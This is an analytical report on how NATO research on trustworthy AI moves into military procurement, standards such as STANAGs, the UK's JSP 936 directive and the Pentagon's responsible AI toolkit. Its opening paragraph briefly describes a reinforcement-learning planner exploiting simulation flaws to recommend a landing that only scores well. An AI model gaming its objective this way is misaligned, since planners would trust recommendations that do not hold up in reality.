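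DIANA also asked for tools that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulation and learns which ones succeed. Such a program may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. For example, if the simulated landing craft never run out of fuel, the program may recommend a landing 500 kilometres away because it scores well in the simulation. To catch such an error, a planner would need to see why the program recommended the landing, or rerun the plan in a second simulation built by other people.

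NATO DIANA (2026) named the ten chosen companies on 9 July, including Hadean, Onebrief, Picogrid and Decent Cybersecurity. Each receives €100,000, which it must spend on demonstrating its product in a cloud environment. A company that wanted to spend half of that on attacking its own model would have to argue that this was part of the demonstration.

NATO planned to hold the demonstrations no later than December 2026, in a simulated setting, with its commands judging how useful each tool could be. Because the setting is simulated, the organisers know the right answers and could score every alarm. In the NATO DIANA announcement, Colonel David of Task Force Maven described the approach as building prototypes quickly, testing them "with the people who fight" and expanding the ones that work. Soldiers are the right people to judge whether a tool is useful, but they may be less able to judge whether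 its probabilities are calibrated, because that takes hundreds of cases and a record of the right answers.

A good demonstration could lead to a prototype contract that allows "extended periods of usage and validation", according to NATO DIANA (2026). Those periods would be a sensible time for serious tests of the model, but neither the challenge nor the announcements say who would write the tests. NATO can also decline to award any contract.

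### Twenty-four months

Allied leaders approved the Rapid Adoption Action Plan in The Hague in June 2025, mainly to speed up the adoption of new technology. The plan's 24-month limit for adoption is a political target, so a country that exceeds it does not breach a contract.

The 2026 programme shows how tight this deadline is. DIANA published the challenges in June 2025, chose the companies in December and started work with them in January. Ten of the fifteen companies in the Mission Track began that stage in August 2026. Even if the time allowed is counted only from when DIANA published the challenges, these ten had about ten months left to find a buyer, finish the product and connect it to the buyer's other equipment.

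Some tests depend on the season and can't be sped up. If a classifier is ready for testing in April, the first heavy snow may be eight months away. Testers could use photographs from previous winters, unless the classifier needs a new kind of camera. They could also generate artificial snow with software, but the classifier might then learn patterns that appear only in the simulated snow. A buyer in a hurry could accept the classifier for summer use only and write that limit into the operating instructions. That would fit the allies' reliability principle, which ties testing to a defined use.

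NATO officials are looking for other ways to save time. At an event reported by AFCEA, they discussed leasing equipment and buying it as a service, with the supplier keeping it up to date. For AI, this would give users new models sooner, but the contract would have to provide for more frequent testing.

### Safeguards from an investor

Companies can also raise money from the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups whose technology has civilian and military uses. Unlike DIANA, the fund has published a policy that applies the Principles of Responsible Use to companies, the *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026). Under this policy, staff assess each company, its business strategy and its technology against the principles before investing. They also look for possible harm to people and ways to reduce it.

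The fund then reviews responsible use every year, including compliance with the EU's AI Act, and agrees with the company on a plan to address important problems. Yearly reviews suit AI quite well because a company may have replaced its model since the last review.

The fund demands safeguards, but mostly by asking companies questions about them. The policy sets no technical test or threshold, so one reviewer might accept a page of assurances that a classifier is reliable, while another might insist on results from winter photographs. The policy also doesn't specify whether the fund would sell its shares if a company refused to fix a problem.

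An investor has the most influence over a company before it invests. If the fund made its investment conditional on a robustness test from an STO study, a company would have a strong reason to run the test. But the test would become a requirement for a fielded system only if a military customer adopted it too. The fund's review could still improve a product that armed forces later buy, though they might never learn why it was better.

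### Task Force X

Task Force X began in the Baltic in January 2025, after concern about the safety of undersea cables and pipelines. NATO wanted to know whether it could quickly deploy commercially available uncrewed vehicles there. Allied Command Transformation leads the effort, but participating countries decide whether to buy anything.

Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X Expands NATO's Route from Technology to Operations* (2026) reports that the first Baltic phase showed industry could deliver uncrewed surveillance systems quickly, in large numbers and at much lower cost than many traditional platforms. In the second phase, participating countries are leading the purchase and deployment of systems in the Baltic Sea. This is a stronger result than most of DIANA's, because equipment has moved from a trial towards regular use.

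The command's article doesn't name the systems that countries bought. It also gives no figures for how many ships the vehicles detected, how often they raised false alarms or how often a person had to take control. NATO may have measured all of these, but without the figures a reader can't tell whether countries chose the vehicles because their AI was reliable or because the vehicles were cheap and available.

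Three further versions have followed:

- In the North Sea, Task Force X is connected with Dutch trials of uncrewed vessels. The participants are studying how crewed and uncrewed systems can protect undersea infrastructure together, and how to counter an enemy's drones.
- In the central Mediterranean, Italy leads a trial with Croatia, Latvia, Slovenia and the United States. It covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.
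- In the Arctic, the STO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation is responsible for delivering the mission, and DIANA's companies supply some of the technology.

Task Force X-Arctic brings NATO's scientists and start-ups closer together than any other programme described here. The research ship *Alliance* left La Spezia for the north on 6 June 2026, according to Ocean News' *NATO Launches Task Force X-Arctic to Strengthen Awareness in the Arctic* (2026). It was due to spend three weeks off Iceland, where the Italian Navy would run the ship and companies from DIANA would test autonomous systems from it. The voyage began an 18-month programme, with a full demonstration due in the summer of 2027.

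The Arctic is a good place to test robustness. Ice, fog and high waves change what cameras and radar pick up, and long distances make communication harder. A program trained to recognise ships in the Mediterranean may mistake a piece of ice for a small boat. A trial at sea would reveal this error even if the engineers had not thought to test for it.

Three weeks is still a short time for measuring rare failures. Suppose failures that force a person to take control happen at random, at a constant average rate. If the true rate is r per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−rT). A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%:

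e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so r ≥ ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

After 21 days without a failure, the tester could conclude that the vehicle fails less than about once a week. Showing that it fails less than once in 90 days would take about 270 failure-free days of operation. Thirteen vehicles could accumulate those days in three weeks, but only if their failures were independent. If all thirteen ran the same software and went through the same storm, the tester would learn much less.

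The calculation also includes only failures that someone notices. If a vehicle stays at sea for three weeks but labels every trawler a warship, its engineers might record no failures. To find the errors, they would have to compare its labels with a reliable list of the ships that were there. Many ships broadcast their identity by radio, which makes such a list easier to compile, but the ships NATO worries about most may switch off their transmitters or send false information.

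Allied Command Transformation mainly describes other kinds of success. In Task Force X, technical teams examine integration, data sharing and interoperability, meaning whether different countries' equipment can work together. The command's *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) warns that fast adoption without interoperability would leave NATO with fragmented systems. The concern is reasonable, because a Polish drone that can't send its pictures to a Danish ship is of little use to the Danes, even if its labels are accurate.

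On this evidence, Task Force X has mostly transferred autonomous vehicles and the skill of connecting them. The maritime research centre has years of experience with both, so some of its knowledge has very probably reached the companies and navies it works with. Under the definition used here, that counts as a partial transition of NATO research, but not as the transition of an identified finding about explainable, robust or verified AI. The trials may also inform research by showing scientists which failures matter. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, told Ocean News that the Arctic work would help allies "define the standards of the future".

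A finding could also get into a product with hardly any paperwork. For example, a scientist from the centre might see a company's software mistake ice for boats and know from earlier research that comparing several radar sweeps would help, because ice drifts with the current while a boat under power usually doesn't. The company's engineers could write the change that evening and test it the next morning. The company might then write in its release notes only that the new version performs better in ice.

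## Certification standards and standardization agreements

An engineer who stops a program from mistaking ice for boats improves one company's product. If NATO put the same lesson into a standard, every navy that adopted the standard could require its suppliers to apply it. A standard could spread a finding more widely than any single contract, but only if someone is required to follow it.

### Who has to follow what

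Four NATO instruments could apply to an image classifier. A toolkit is a set of checklists, templates and software that helps a team build or buy AI responsibly. In a self-assessment, a project's leaders answer questions about their own work. A certification standard sets the conditions a project must meet to earn a certificate. A standardization agreement (STANAG) records countries' agreement to implement a particular standard.

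| Instrument | Who must follow it | What it could do about a classifier that misses tanks in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | Nobody; it is meant for NATO bodies, and allies may use it | Remind the team to test in winter |
| Self-assessment | Leaders of NATO's own AI projects | Make the team state whether it tested in winter |
| Certification standard | NATO bodies, once NATO issues it | Withhold a certificate until the team has tested in winter |
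| STANAG | Countries that ratify it, within any reservations they make | Commit those countries to the same winter test |

The first three rows follow NATO's published mandate for its data and AI review board (DARB). None of the four instruments binds a company directly. A supplier has to run a winter test only if a buyer puts it in a contract.

### The board's unfinished standard

Allied defence ministers agreed to create the board on 13 October 2022, and NATO announced that its first task would be a certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board first met on 7 February 2023, with lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists among its members. It started work on the standard that day and was due to finish by the end of 2023, according to NATO (2023).

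The standard was supposed to turn the six Principles of Responsible Use into "concrete checks and balances" that both companies and public institutions could apply. NATO was already piloting AI for imagery analysis, so an image classifier could have been one of the first projects to go through the checks.

According to the mandate, this will be a "process standard", which governs how people work rather than how well their product performs. It might require a team to write down what its classifier is for, name the person responsible, test it in the conditions where it will be used, and keep the results. A team could do all of this, find that the classifier detects only 70% of tanks in snow, and still earn the certificate. To prevent that, the standard would also have to make the team set a pass mark and meet it.

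Regulating the process makes sense because one standard can require the teams building a classifier, a translator and a planning tool to declare a use and test for it, even though the three systems have no useful pass mark in common. STO research could supply a list of conditions known to cause errors, such as snow, new camouflage or a different camera. Under its mandate, the board will draw on NATO's own projects and on good practice from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The mandate doesn't mention the STO, but an STO scientist could contribute as a national nominee or through another NATO body.

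The deadline passed without any announcement that the standard was ready. In May 2024 Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, gave a public presentation on the board's work, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). She listed standards, assessments and toolkits among the board's tasks but mentioned no finished standard, and she warned that the technology was developing faster than rules and standards. Two months later, under its revised AI strategy, NATO still had to develop a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certifying AI, which sounds like an earlier step than a certification standard.

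The latest official account is NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026. It describes the board as the focal point of NATO's efforts to govern AI responsibly. The page's timeline shows that work on the standard began in February 2023 but doesn't show that it was completed. It also lists much smaller events, such as the launch of a web portal for a competition with Ukraine, so it would probably have listed a finished standard.

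NATO most likely hasn't issued the standard, almost three years after the deadline. It could have issued one for internal use only, but the standard was meant to help companies and build public trust, and an unpublished one would do little of either.

The delay matters because NATO's bodies have to comply with the standard only "once issued". If there was no standard in March 2025, NCIA had no certificate to ask for when it bought Maven.

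That left the self-assessments, which project owners are supposed to complete periodically. They are cheap, and the people who run a project usually know its weaknesses better than a visiting inspector. But those people also have deadlines to meet, which may discourage them from reporting problems. The mandate doesn't specify who checks their answers or what happens to a project that falls short.

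Much would depend on how specific the questions are. A team with only summer photographs could sincerely answer "yes" to "Have you tested the system adequately?" It would be harder to give a misleading answer to "In which conditions did you test, on how many images, and how many errors did you find?", and an outsider could check that answer against the test records.

Under its mandate, the board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, but somebody still has to decide which barriers are necessary. If every project could get a certificate within hours, certification wouldn't keep a bad classifier out of a headquarters.

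NATO has put more visible effort into testing products. Its Rapid Adoption Action Plan calls for "NATO standards of approval" and the innovation badge described earlier. In March 2026, a NATO test range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. At the Ankara summit that July, the allies announced a marketplace for counter-drone equipment that NATO has tested. Such tests could reveal that a drone performs badly even when its paperwork is perfect. NATO doesn't say whether the Latvian campaign measured the errors of any AI component separately from the rest of the drone.

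### A toolkit that NATO has not published

The board's other main product is its toolkits, one of which is based on the Pentagon's online checklist for responsible AI. By 2024, Pentagon staff had developed a version of the checklist with NATO. Matthew K. Johnson, a Pentagon official, said at a conference that they had matched it to NATO's six principles and its life cycle for AI projects. He told Breaking Defense that the NATO version wasn't public (*Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*).

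In *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, Brooks (2024) says one purpose was to help allies build shared assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For a classifier, the main claim might be that it finds 95% of tanks in snow. Test records would support that claim, and information about where and when the photographs were taken would support the test records. If two countries organised their cases in the same way, each could quickly see what evidence was missing from the other's.

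Johnson hoped that a country might eventually accept an ally's certification of a model without repeating the work. If all 32 allies wanted the same classifier, this could avoid up to 31 rounds of testing, but any mistake in the one remaining round would affect all 32 countries. A sensible compromise would be for the certifying country to share its test conditions with the certificate. If Spain had tested the classifier only in summer, for example, Norway could see that and add a winter test.

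There is no public evidence that anyone has applied the NATO version to a real system. In August 2024 Brooks listed trials with international partners and tabletop exercises with allies as future work, and neither he nor Johnson named a NATO system. NATO may well have used the toolkit since then, but unless the NATO version also contained a question or test from an STO study, its use would mainly show the influence of Pentagon practice, because the NATO version started from the American one.

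### One winter test on its way to a STANAG

A standardization agreement (STANAG) could take a finding beyond NATO's own bodies into national forces. A directive from NATO (2022), still in force in August 2026, sets out the procedure. The STANAG is a covering document in which countries agree to implement a separate standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". That standard contains the technical content and may be NATO's own or a civilian one.

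Suppose an STO study finds that snow makes image classifiers miss tanks, and a Norwegian officer wants every ally to test for this. The proposed rule requires a classifier to find at least 95% of tanks in snow and to pass the 59-photograph test described earlier. The directive divides the work into seven phases.

The first step is to identify a requirement, which for a STANAG must concern interoperability. A Norwegian drone's error rate is a national matter if the drone sends its labels only to Norwegian soldiers, but if it also sends them to a Danish artillery unit, the Danes need to know how far they can trust the label "tank". The officer's proposal would therefore have a better chance if it dealt with labels that allies share.

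In the second phase, a senior committee called a tasking authority decides whether the need is real. Allies and the relevant NATO bodies receive the proposal and an inquiry form. A country might reply that its own test is stricter, or that it doesn't want to reveal how its classifiers perform. If the committee is satisfied, it approves a task that specifies what the drafters must produce.

In the third phase, drafting, a working group first looks for an existing standard, since using non-NATO standards is one of the directive's core principles. If nothing suitable exists, the group writes its own. It would have to decide how much snow must cover a vehicle, whether a tank half hidden by a barn counts, and who confirms that the labels are correct. An STO study would be most valuable here if it had measured how the error rate changes with snow cover.

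The drafters would also have to keep the test photographs secret from suppliers. Drawing 59 photographs at random from a large collection for each test would be safer than reusing a fixed set.

Ratification comes fourth. A country with little snow might ratify the agreement but reserve the right to skip the test for equipment that stays at home. If 24 of the 32 allies ratified and six of those reserved the right to use their own method, 18 countries would share a test, so the Danish gunners would still have to ask where a label came from.

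The fifth phase, promulgation, is the official release of the agreement, which can include a common date for it to take effect. Implementation follows, and ratifying countries are expected to comply "to the maximum extent possible", which gives them some discretion. Their defence ministries have to write the winter test into contracts, and a country that isn't buying a classifier has nothing to change. The STO finding affects a fielded system only when a classifier bought under such a contract enters service.

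The last phase is review and maintenance. The working group might have to add a new type of tank or infrared photographs to the collection. Minor and major changes follow separate procedures, so the group doesn't always have to start again.

An easier option is a standardization recommendation, or STANREC, which NATO uses only for equipment. It could describe the winter test as good practice without committing any country to it. Countries might agree to that sooner, but a ministry in a hurry could ignore it. The directive also provides a fast-track procedure for standards.

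### What existing agreements do about learned software

It is uncertain whether NATO already has a STANAG or STANREC specifically about AI. Neither its revised AI strategy nor its November 2026 page on innovation gives the number or title of one, in force or in draft. Both are policy documents rather than lists of standards, so the omission is only weak evidence that none exists.

An image classifier would already come under some general agreements, but these mostly cover data exchange. STANAGs 4774 and 4778, which Maven is said to follow, cover security labels. A Ukrainian Ministry of Defence catalogue of NATO standards includes a 2013 guide to NATO's standard interface for image libraries. A classifier could retrieve a photograph through that interface and attach a correctly formatted security label to its answer, but still misidentify a tank in the photograph.

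AOP-52, one of two older documents that deal more directly with safety, is NATO's guidance on software safety for munitions and the computers that control them. Under this kind of guidance, an assessor decides how thoroughly to check software based on how much harm it could do and how much control it has. A program that can launch a missile by itself needs more scrutiny than one that shows a suggestion to an operator.

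That reasoning works just as well for a neural network, but the assessor will find it harder to trace a safety requirement into the code. In conventional software, a rule such as "do not arm within 200 metres of the launcher" might correspond to a few lines that a reviewer can read. A neural network has no such lines for "do not label a school bus as a troop carrier", because its behaviour depends on perhaps millions of numbers set during training, and a reviewer can learn very little from reading them.

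A designer can avoid part of this problem by putting a small conventional program between the network and the weapon. The network might propose a target, and the program would block any target inside a protected area. An assessor can check the program thoroughly with existing methods. But the program would not protect a school bus outside that area, so the network's error rate still matters.

STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones that weigh between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes. Its first edition, from 2009, excludes flight that the drone's crew can't predict, so it might not cover an autopilot that learned its behaviour. It covers cameras and other payloads only where they might endanger the aircraft. A classifier for the camera's pictures would almost certainly fall outside the agreement, because it could mislabel vehicles without affecting the drone's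 ability to fly.

Airworthiness officials also rely heavily on analysing a design, because catastrophic failures are too rare to measure by flying. If they allow one such failure in a million flight hours, showing that a design meets this limit by flight tests alone would take about three million hours without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for uncrewed vessels. To reach that total, a hundred drones would have to fly day and night for more than three years. For an engine or a wing, engineers can use their knowledge of materials and loads in place of most of those tests, but they have no comparably reliable theory of how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

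Civil aviation has the same problem. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint standard, ARP 6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft. NATO could adopt the result under a STANAG, as its directive encourages, instead of writing its own.

### The European Defence Agency's list

That aviation standard is one of 56 on a list from the European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU countries cooperate on defence. The list accompanies the agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by experts from defence ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA. Twenty-three countries belong to both NATO and the EU, so many of the same ministries could use the list.

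The European Defence Agency marks 27 of the standards on the list as published and 28 as drafts, proposals or otherwise unfinished. It gives no date for the remaining entry. The list was slightly out of date, since ISO, the international standards organisation, had already published at least one of the "unfinished" documents in 2024. Even so, about half the standards were still being developed, including all three filed under explainability, which were drafts.

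The list includes no NATO documents, not even STANAG 4671, so the compilers may have skipped NATO's standards altogether. The list is therefore only weak evidence that NATO had no AI standard in force in May 2025, even though the compilers had every reason to include one.

For the winter test, the most relevant entries are the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. The second part, from 2023, deals with formal proofs, which typically concern small changes to an image. If f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, the engineer tries to show that

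f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

where ε is a small number. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 255, an ε of 2 would allow for a little camera noise. Snow is a much larger change, because it can turn a dark green pixel with a brightness of 60 into a white one of 230. A proof for ε = 2 says nothing about that. An ε of 170 would allow enough change to turn a picture of a tank into a picture of almost anything, so no useful classifier could satisfy it.

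The third part was still under development. It covers statistical methods, which are closer to the test with 59 photographs. A NATO working group that took up the winter test in 2025 would have found that the published standard covered a different kind of change and that the standard closer to the test was unfinished.

Besides a plan for managing AI standards in defence, the white paper recommends a common way to evaluate general-purpose AI and step-by-step management of changes to AI systems. It also recommends a shift towards *runtime assurance*, in which a separate monitor checks a system while it is working, not just before delivery.

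For the image classifier, a monitor could flag pictures that look unlike those used in testing and send them to an analyst. Suppose the classifier misses 20 of every 100 tanks pictured in snow, and the monitor flags 90 of those 100 pictures. The classifier handles the other ten alone and misses about two, if the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Misses that no analyst reviews fall from 20 to about two, but the analyst has 90 pictures to examine, which over a long winter might be too much work for the classifier to be worth using.

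NATO's standard would be binding on its own bodies, but it apparently hasn't been issued. The European Defence Agency's white paper is public but not binding. The agency calls its approach "food for thought" and says ministries may use the paper as a reference for future research. By the degrees used in this report, a ministry that read the paper would have received guidance, and a requirement would come later, if at all.

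Europe's civilian AI standards have also been late. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to complete a set for the EU's AI Act by 30 April 2025, but in its list the EDA warned of a delay until late that year. Since even organisations that specialise in standards have been slow to write them for AI, NATO's missed deadline isn't good evidence of unusual neglect. The act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, but a company that sells to both civilian and military markets may apply the same standards to everything it makes.

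### Whether to write the standard now

Some NATO officials think agreement on rules is more urgent than better software. Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, said in May 2026 that the alliance's advantage in AI "runs primarily through governance". He was talking about AI that helps analysts monitor adversaries, and he called for near-term agreements on policies and data standards, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). His call suggests that at least some of the necessary agreements didn't exist yet.

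Allies that exchange results have a strong reason to agree on standards early. If one country's software reports "tank, 90%" and another's reports "armoured vehicle, high confidence", a headquarters can't combine the two properly, however good each classifier is. The longer the countries wait, the more equipment they will have to change. Suppliers also have little reason to pay for a winter test until they know several buyers will accept the result.

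The opposite worry is that a standard will preserve methods that soon become outdated. NATO documents can last a long time. For example, the August 2026 catalogue from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence still includes guidance from 1992 on human factors in deciding how much to automate. Some of that guidance may still be useful, since people's attention spans haven't changed much. But a test method for neural networks from 1992 would be of little use today, and one from 2022 might not cover language models.

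A bad test can also do harm before it becomes outdated. If a STANAG measured robustness only against small pixel changes, suppliers would compete on that measure. A classifier could score very well on the test and still fail in snow, and its buyers might feel safer than they would have with no standard.

Another objection is that no single test suits every military use. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) divides military activity into 75 contexts, by combining five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict, and argues that NATO's principles need a different interpretation in each. An underwater vehicle has to classify objects from noisy sonar within moments, so its operators need to see the confidence level of each classification. People who steer satellites away from debris often have hours or days, so they can study a detailed record of the calculation.

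This is a good argument against one pass mark for everything. It is weaker against a process standard, which can require each team to name its context and choose a suitable test. The argument also does not imply that every product needs 75 tests, since most systems will be used in only a few of the contexts. The harder problem is that a team that can choose its own test may choose an easy one.

The two sides disagree less if the standard separates the parts that change slowly from those that change fast. Any test report should give the model version, the test conditions, and the numbers of trials and errors. A Danish officer who learned that a classifier had missed one tank in 93 randomly chosen winter photographs could judge the classifier without knowing how its network worked. This information will still be useful when today's networks are obsolete, so the allies could agree on a common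 form for it now.

Meerveld and Lindelauf propose a military database of AI incidents with a common classification. If one user reported that a classifier had mistaken snow-covered tanks for rocks, others would learn of the problem before anyone had agreed on a test for winter conditions. Countries might hesitate to share such reports because an enemy could exploit them, so the database would need restricted access.

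The methods and pass marks could then go in a separate document that is easier to revise. NATO already does this in other fields. One agreement on experimental naval tactics dates from 2004, but the manual it covers had reached its 24th version by December 2025. If the allies handled the winter test the same way, a working group could add a new kind of camouflage to the photographs without asking 32 countries to ratify the agreement again.

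## How national procurement uses the research

A defence ministry that wants a winter test for image classifiers can write one into its next contract without waiting for a STANAG. National ministries also buy far more equipment than NATO does, and many scientists in STO task groups work for laboratories that advise those ministries. In principle, that makes national procurement the most likely route from the research to soldiers.

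### From a laboratory to a buyer

Research can reach national buyers directly through the people who worked on it. Paul Thomas of Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, led SET-322, the task group on evaluating tracking software. If the British Army bought a tracker next year, Thomas or a colleague could tell the buyers how to score it.

For a research finding to affect a purchase, the scientist has to hear about the purchase, the buyers have to listen, someone has to turn the advice into a requirement, and the ministry has to enforce that requirement if the supplier falls short. To use invented figures, if each step had an even chance of happening, the finding would affect about 6% of purchases. SET-322 had members from 12 NATO countries. If each country made one such purchase, independently of the others, the chance that the finding affected at least one of them would be about 54% (1 − 0.9375^12).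 This route can therefore fail in most countries and still work in one.

If NATO's research groups and a national procurement office share staff, that alone is weak evidence that the research has influenced procurement. A citation is better evidence, so the best places to look are national documents that list their sources.

### What JSP 936 requires

Britain's Ministry of Defence has published a detailed document of this kind, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It is a directive for all British defence projects that include AI. It covers image recognition for surveillance and language models for personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office tools. In the directive, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks recommended practice. The table applies some of its main provisions to the tank classifier.

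| Subject | What the project team has to do | Example for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Must define the conditions in which the AI may work | State whether they include snow |
| Performance | Must set targets and demonstrate them, with more evidence where failure would do more harm | Find 95% of tanks in snow |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Must show that the AI behaves safely outside its approved conditions | Show what it does with an unknown vehicle |
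| Data | Must keep training, test and verification data separate | Verify it on photographs that its developers haven't used |
| Explanation | Should design models to explain their outputs and show uncertainty in terms users understand | Give the analyst a confidence level |
| Updates | Must test both old and new behaviour | Repeat the winter test after retraining |
| Suppliers | Must have as much confidence in bought AI as in the ministry's own | Ask the supplier for the same evidence |

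These duties cover explainability, robustness and verification. A team that followed them all would probably discover that its classifier failed in snow, but the team decides how well the classifier must perform to pass. As one possible benchmark, the directive suggests that AI replacing an existing method perform at least as well overall as that method.

A classifier could meet this benchmark and still perform poorly in winter. Suppose analysts find 90% of tanks in every season, while a classifier finds 98% in summer and 70% in winter. If 80% of the photographs are from summer, the classifier finds 92.4% overall and beats the analysts. The buyer would need a separate target for winter, and the team has a good reason to set one because of the duty to define operating conditions.

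The Ministry of Defence also accepts that explaining an individual decision can be difficult or impossible, and treats testing as critically important for that reason. Testing can show an analyst how often the classifier's tank labels are wrong, even if the analyst never learns why it labelled one vehicle a tank.

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, is mandatory, but teams can depart from a requirement they can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. In a cover note, the ministry calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A project can therefore meet parts of it late without breaking the rules.

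### Where the directive's ideas came from

Only one of the 13 works in the directive's reference list is NATO research, *Science and Technology Trends 2020–2040*, from the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, which also produced the 2022 review of AI studies. The British drafters quote the report's definition of autonomy alongside their own. They cite it again in a passage on teams of people and machines, though this may be a numbering mistake, because the next work on the list is a British paper called *Human-Machine Teaming*.

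This is a documented case of a national directive using an STO publication. But the directive uses it for a definition of autonomy, which isn't a finding about trustworthy AI and wouldn't help anyone test a classifier.

The directive's criteria for good data are a better example of research reaching buyers. They come from a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson in an academic computing journal, cited in a footnote. Data should be relevant to the intended use, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance matters when something important is rare. If only 20 of 10,000 photographs show a new type of tank, a classifier that never recognises it can still be right 99.8% of the time. The directive therefore recommends considering whether rare types need extra examples.

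Ashmore seems to have worked at Dstl at the time, although the directive doesn't name his employer. If so, a government scientist's published work went into government policy, much as the theory of national laboratories would predict. It still wouldn't be a NATO transition, because even if Ashmore had also served on an STO task group, the citation would show only that the drafters used the journal article. The four criteria come under "should", so they count as guidance, the second of the five degrees, rather than a requirement.

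The ministry also directs its staff to a short Dstl guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems. Dstl helped create a set of cards that prompt project teams to discuss AI ethics, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on the cards' website. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which had a Dstl co-author, warned that an enemy might deceive military AI, perhaps with AI of its own. JSP 936 now requires teams to analyse that threat.

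Dstl's scientists may have refined some of these ideas in STO meetings or developed them entirely in Britain. The published documents don't show which.

NATO may yet have more influence on the second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance. In 2024 the ministry expected this part to draw on the work of NATO's data and AI review board, including its planned certification standard. NATO apparently hasn't issued the standard, and because the British guidance isn't public, outsiders can't check what the drafters used instead.

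### The first year under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's own *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives the fullest account of compliance. It describes the work of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office. Each has a senior officer for responsible AI, who must submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

The ministry concluded that the work was at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but every officer identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant problem in their statement. Organisations also needed more consistent contract terms. The senior officers don't test or certify AI themselves, so their assurances aren't test results. The report doesn't name any AI system that has met the directive's requirements, or give an error rate for one.

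Parliament has looked mainly at skills. The House of Commons Defence Committee presented a report on AI in January 2025, but the ministry had published JSP 936 only two months earlier, so it was too soon to judge compliance with it. Emma Lewell-Buck, who presented the report, told MPs that it didn't focus on ethics because a House of Lords committee had already examined safety and international law (Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025)). According to the consultancy Guidehouse, the Defence Committee noted that the ministry had missed several targets in its digital strategy.

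*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the committee's finding that AI experts had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. This affects whether research reaches fielded systems, because a Dstl scientist can't improve a contract without helping to write it.

The directive sets duties to monitor an AI system and to show that it still behaves acceptably after each change, but CSIS also found that these duties hadn't yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard terms deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and weren't written with training data or model weights in mind. A buyer without rights to the test data might need the supplier's permission to repeat the winter test.

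Outside specialists have reached similar conclusions. A June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Hiring outside testers is only a partial answer for now, because both the supply of such services and the demand for them are limited, as Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*.

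Since April 2026 the ministry has used a three-month procurement process for software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average. Three months is enough time to run an existing test, but probably not to design one and agree on it with suppliers. A ready-made test from an STO group would therefore be more useful to a British buyer now than under the old system.

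The Army's ASGARD programme, which includes AI to support military decisions, would be a good place to look for such a test. According to CSIS, 26 suppliers have contracts under a framework worth £900 million. To learn what standards the suppliers' tools had to meet, outsiders would need to see a requirement, a test plan or a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use). Teams on many British projects now fill in a standard "model card" for each AI system. If the ministry published one completed card for a system in service, readers might learn how testers had checked it.

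The ministry's AI Model Arena may be the most promising way for research to influence procurement. It tests models before purchase in realistic missions, with varied inputs and simulated attacks. CSIS recommends making this pilot permanent, with Dstl providing secure facilities and helping to design the tests. If the ministry agreed and used the results to reject weak products, scientists who serve on STO task groups could write British acceptance tests.

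### The Pentagon's voluntary toolkit

The United States took a more flexible approach. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, first published in November 2023, guides a project from its first idea to daily use. It combines assessment questions with a list of software tools that help teams answer them. Teams should deal with some questions, labeled "gate", before moving to the next stage. For the classifier, a gate might be a winter test, but the project would often have to define the measure and the threshold itself.

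The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own, but developers of autonomous weapons can use it to provide evidence the Pentagon has required. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on those weapons, projects have had to show that they plan to follow the department's AI principles. A classifier that only labels photographs for an analyst isn't an autonomous weapon, so its developers wouldn't normally have to show this under the directive.

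Some of the toolkit's methods closely resemble those in NATO's research. It recommends measuring uncertainty, which the 2021 robustness paper also covered, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. But the Department of Defense says most of the listed tools are standard open-source products that its staff found through market research. NATO's scientists and the Pentagon's staff probably drew on the same academic and commercial work. The documented influence runs from the Pentagon to NATO, whose version of the toolkit started from the American one.

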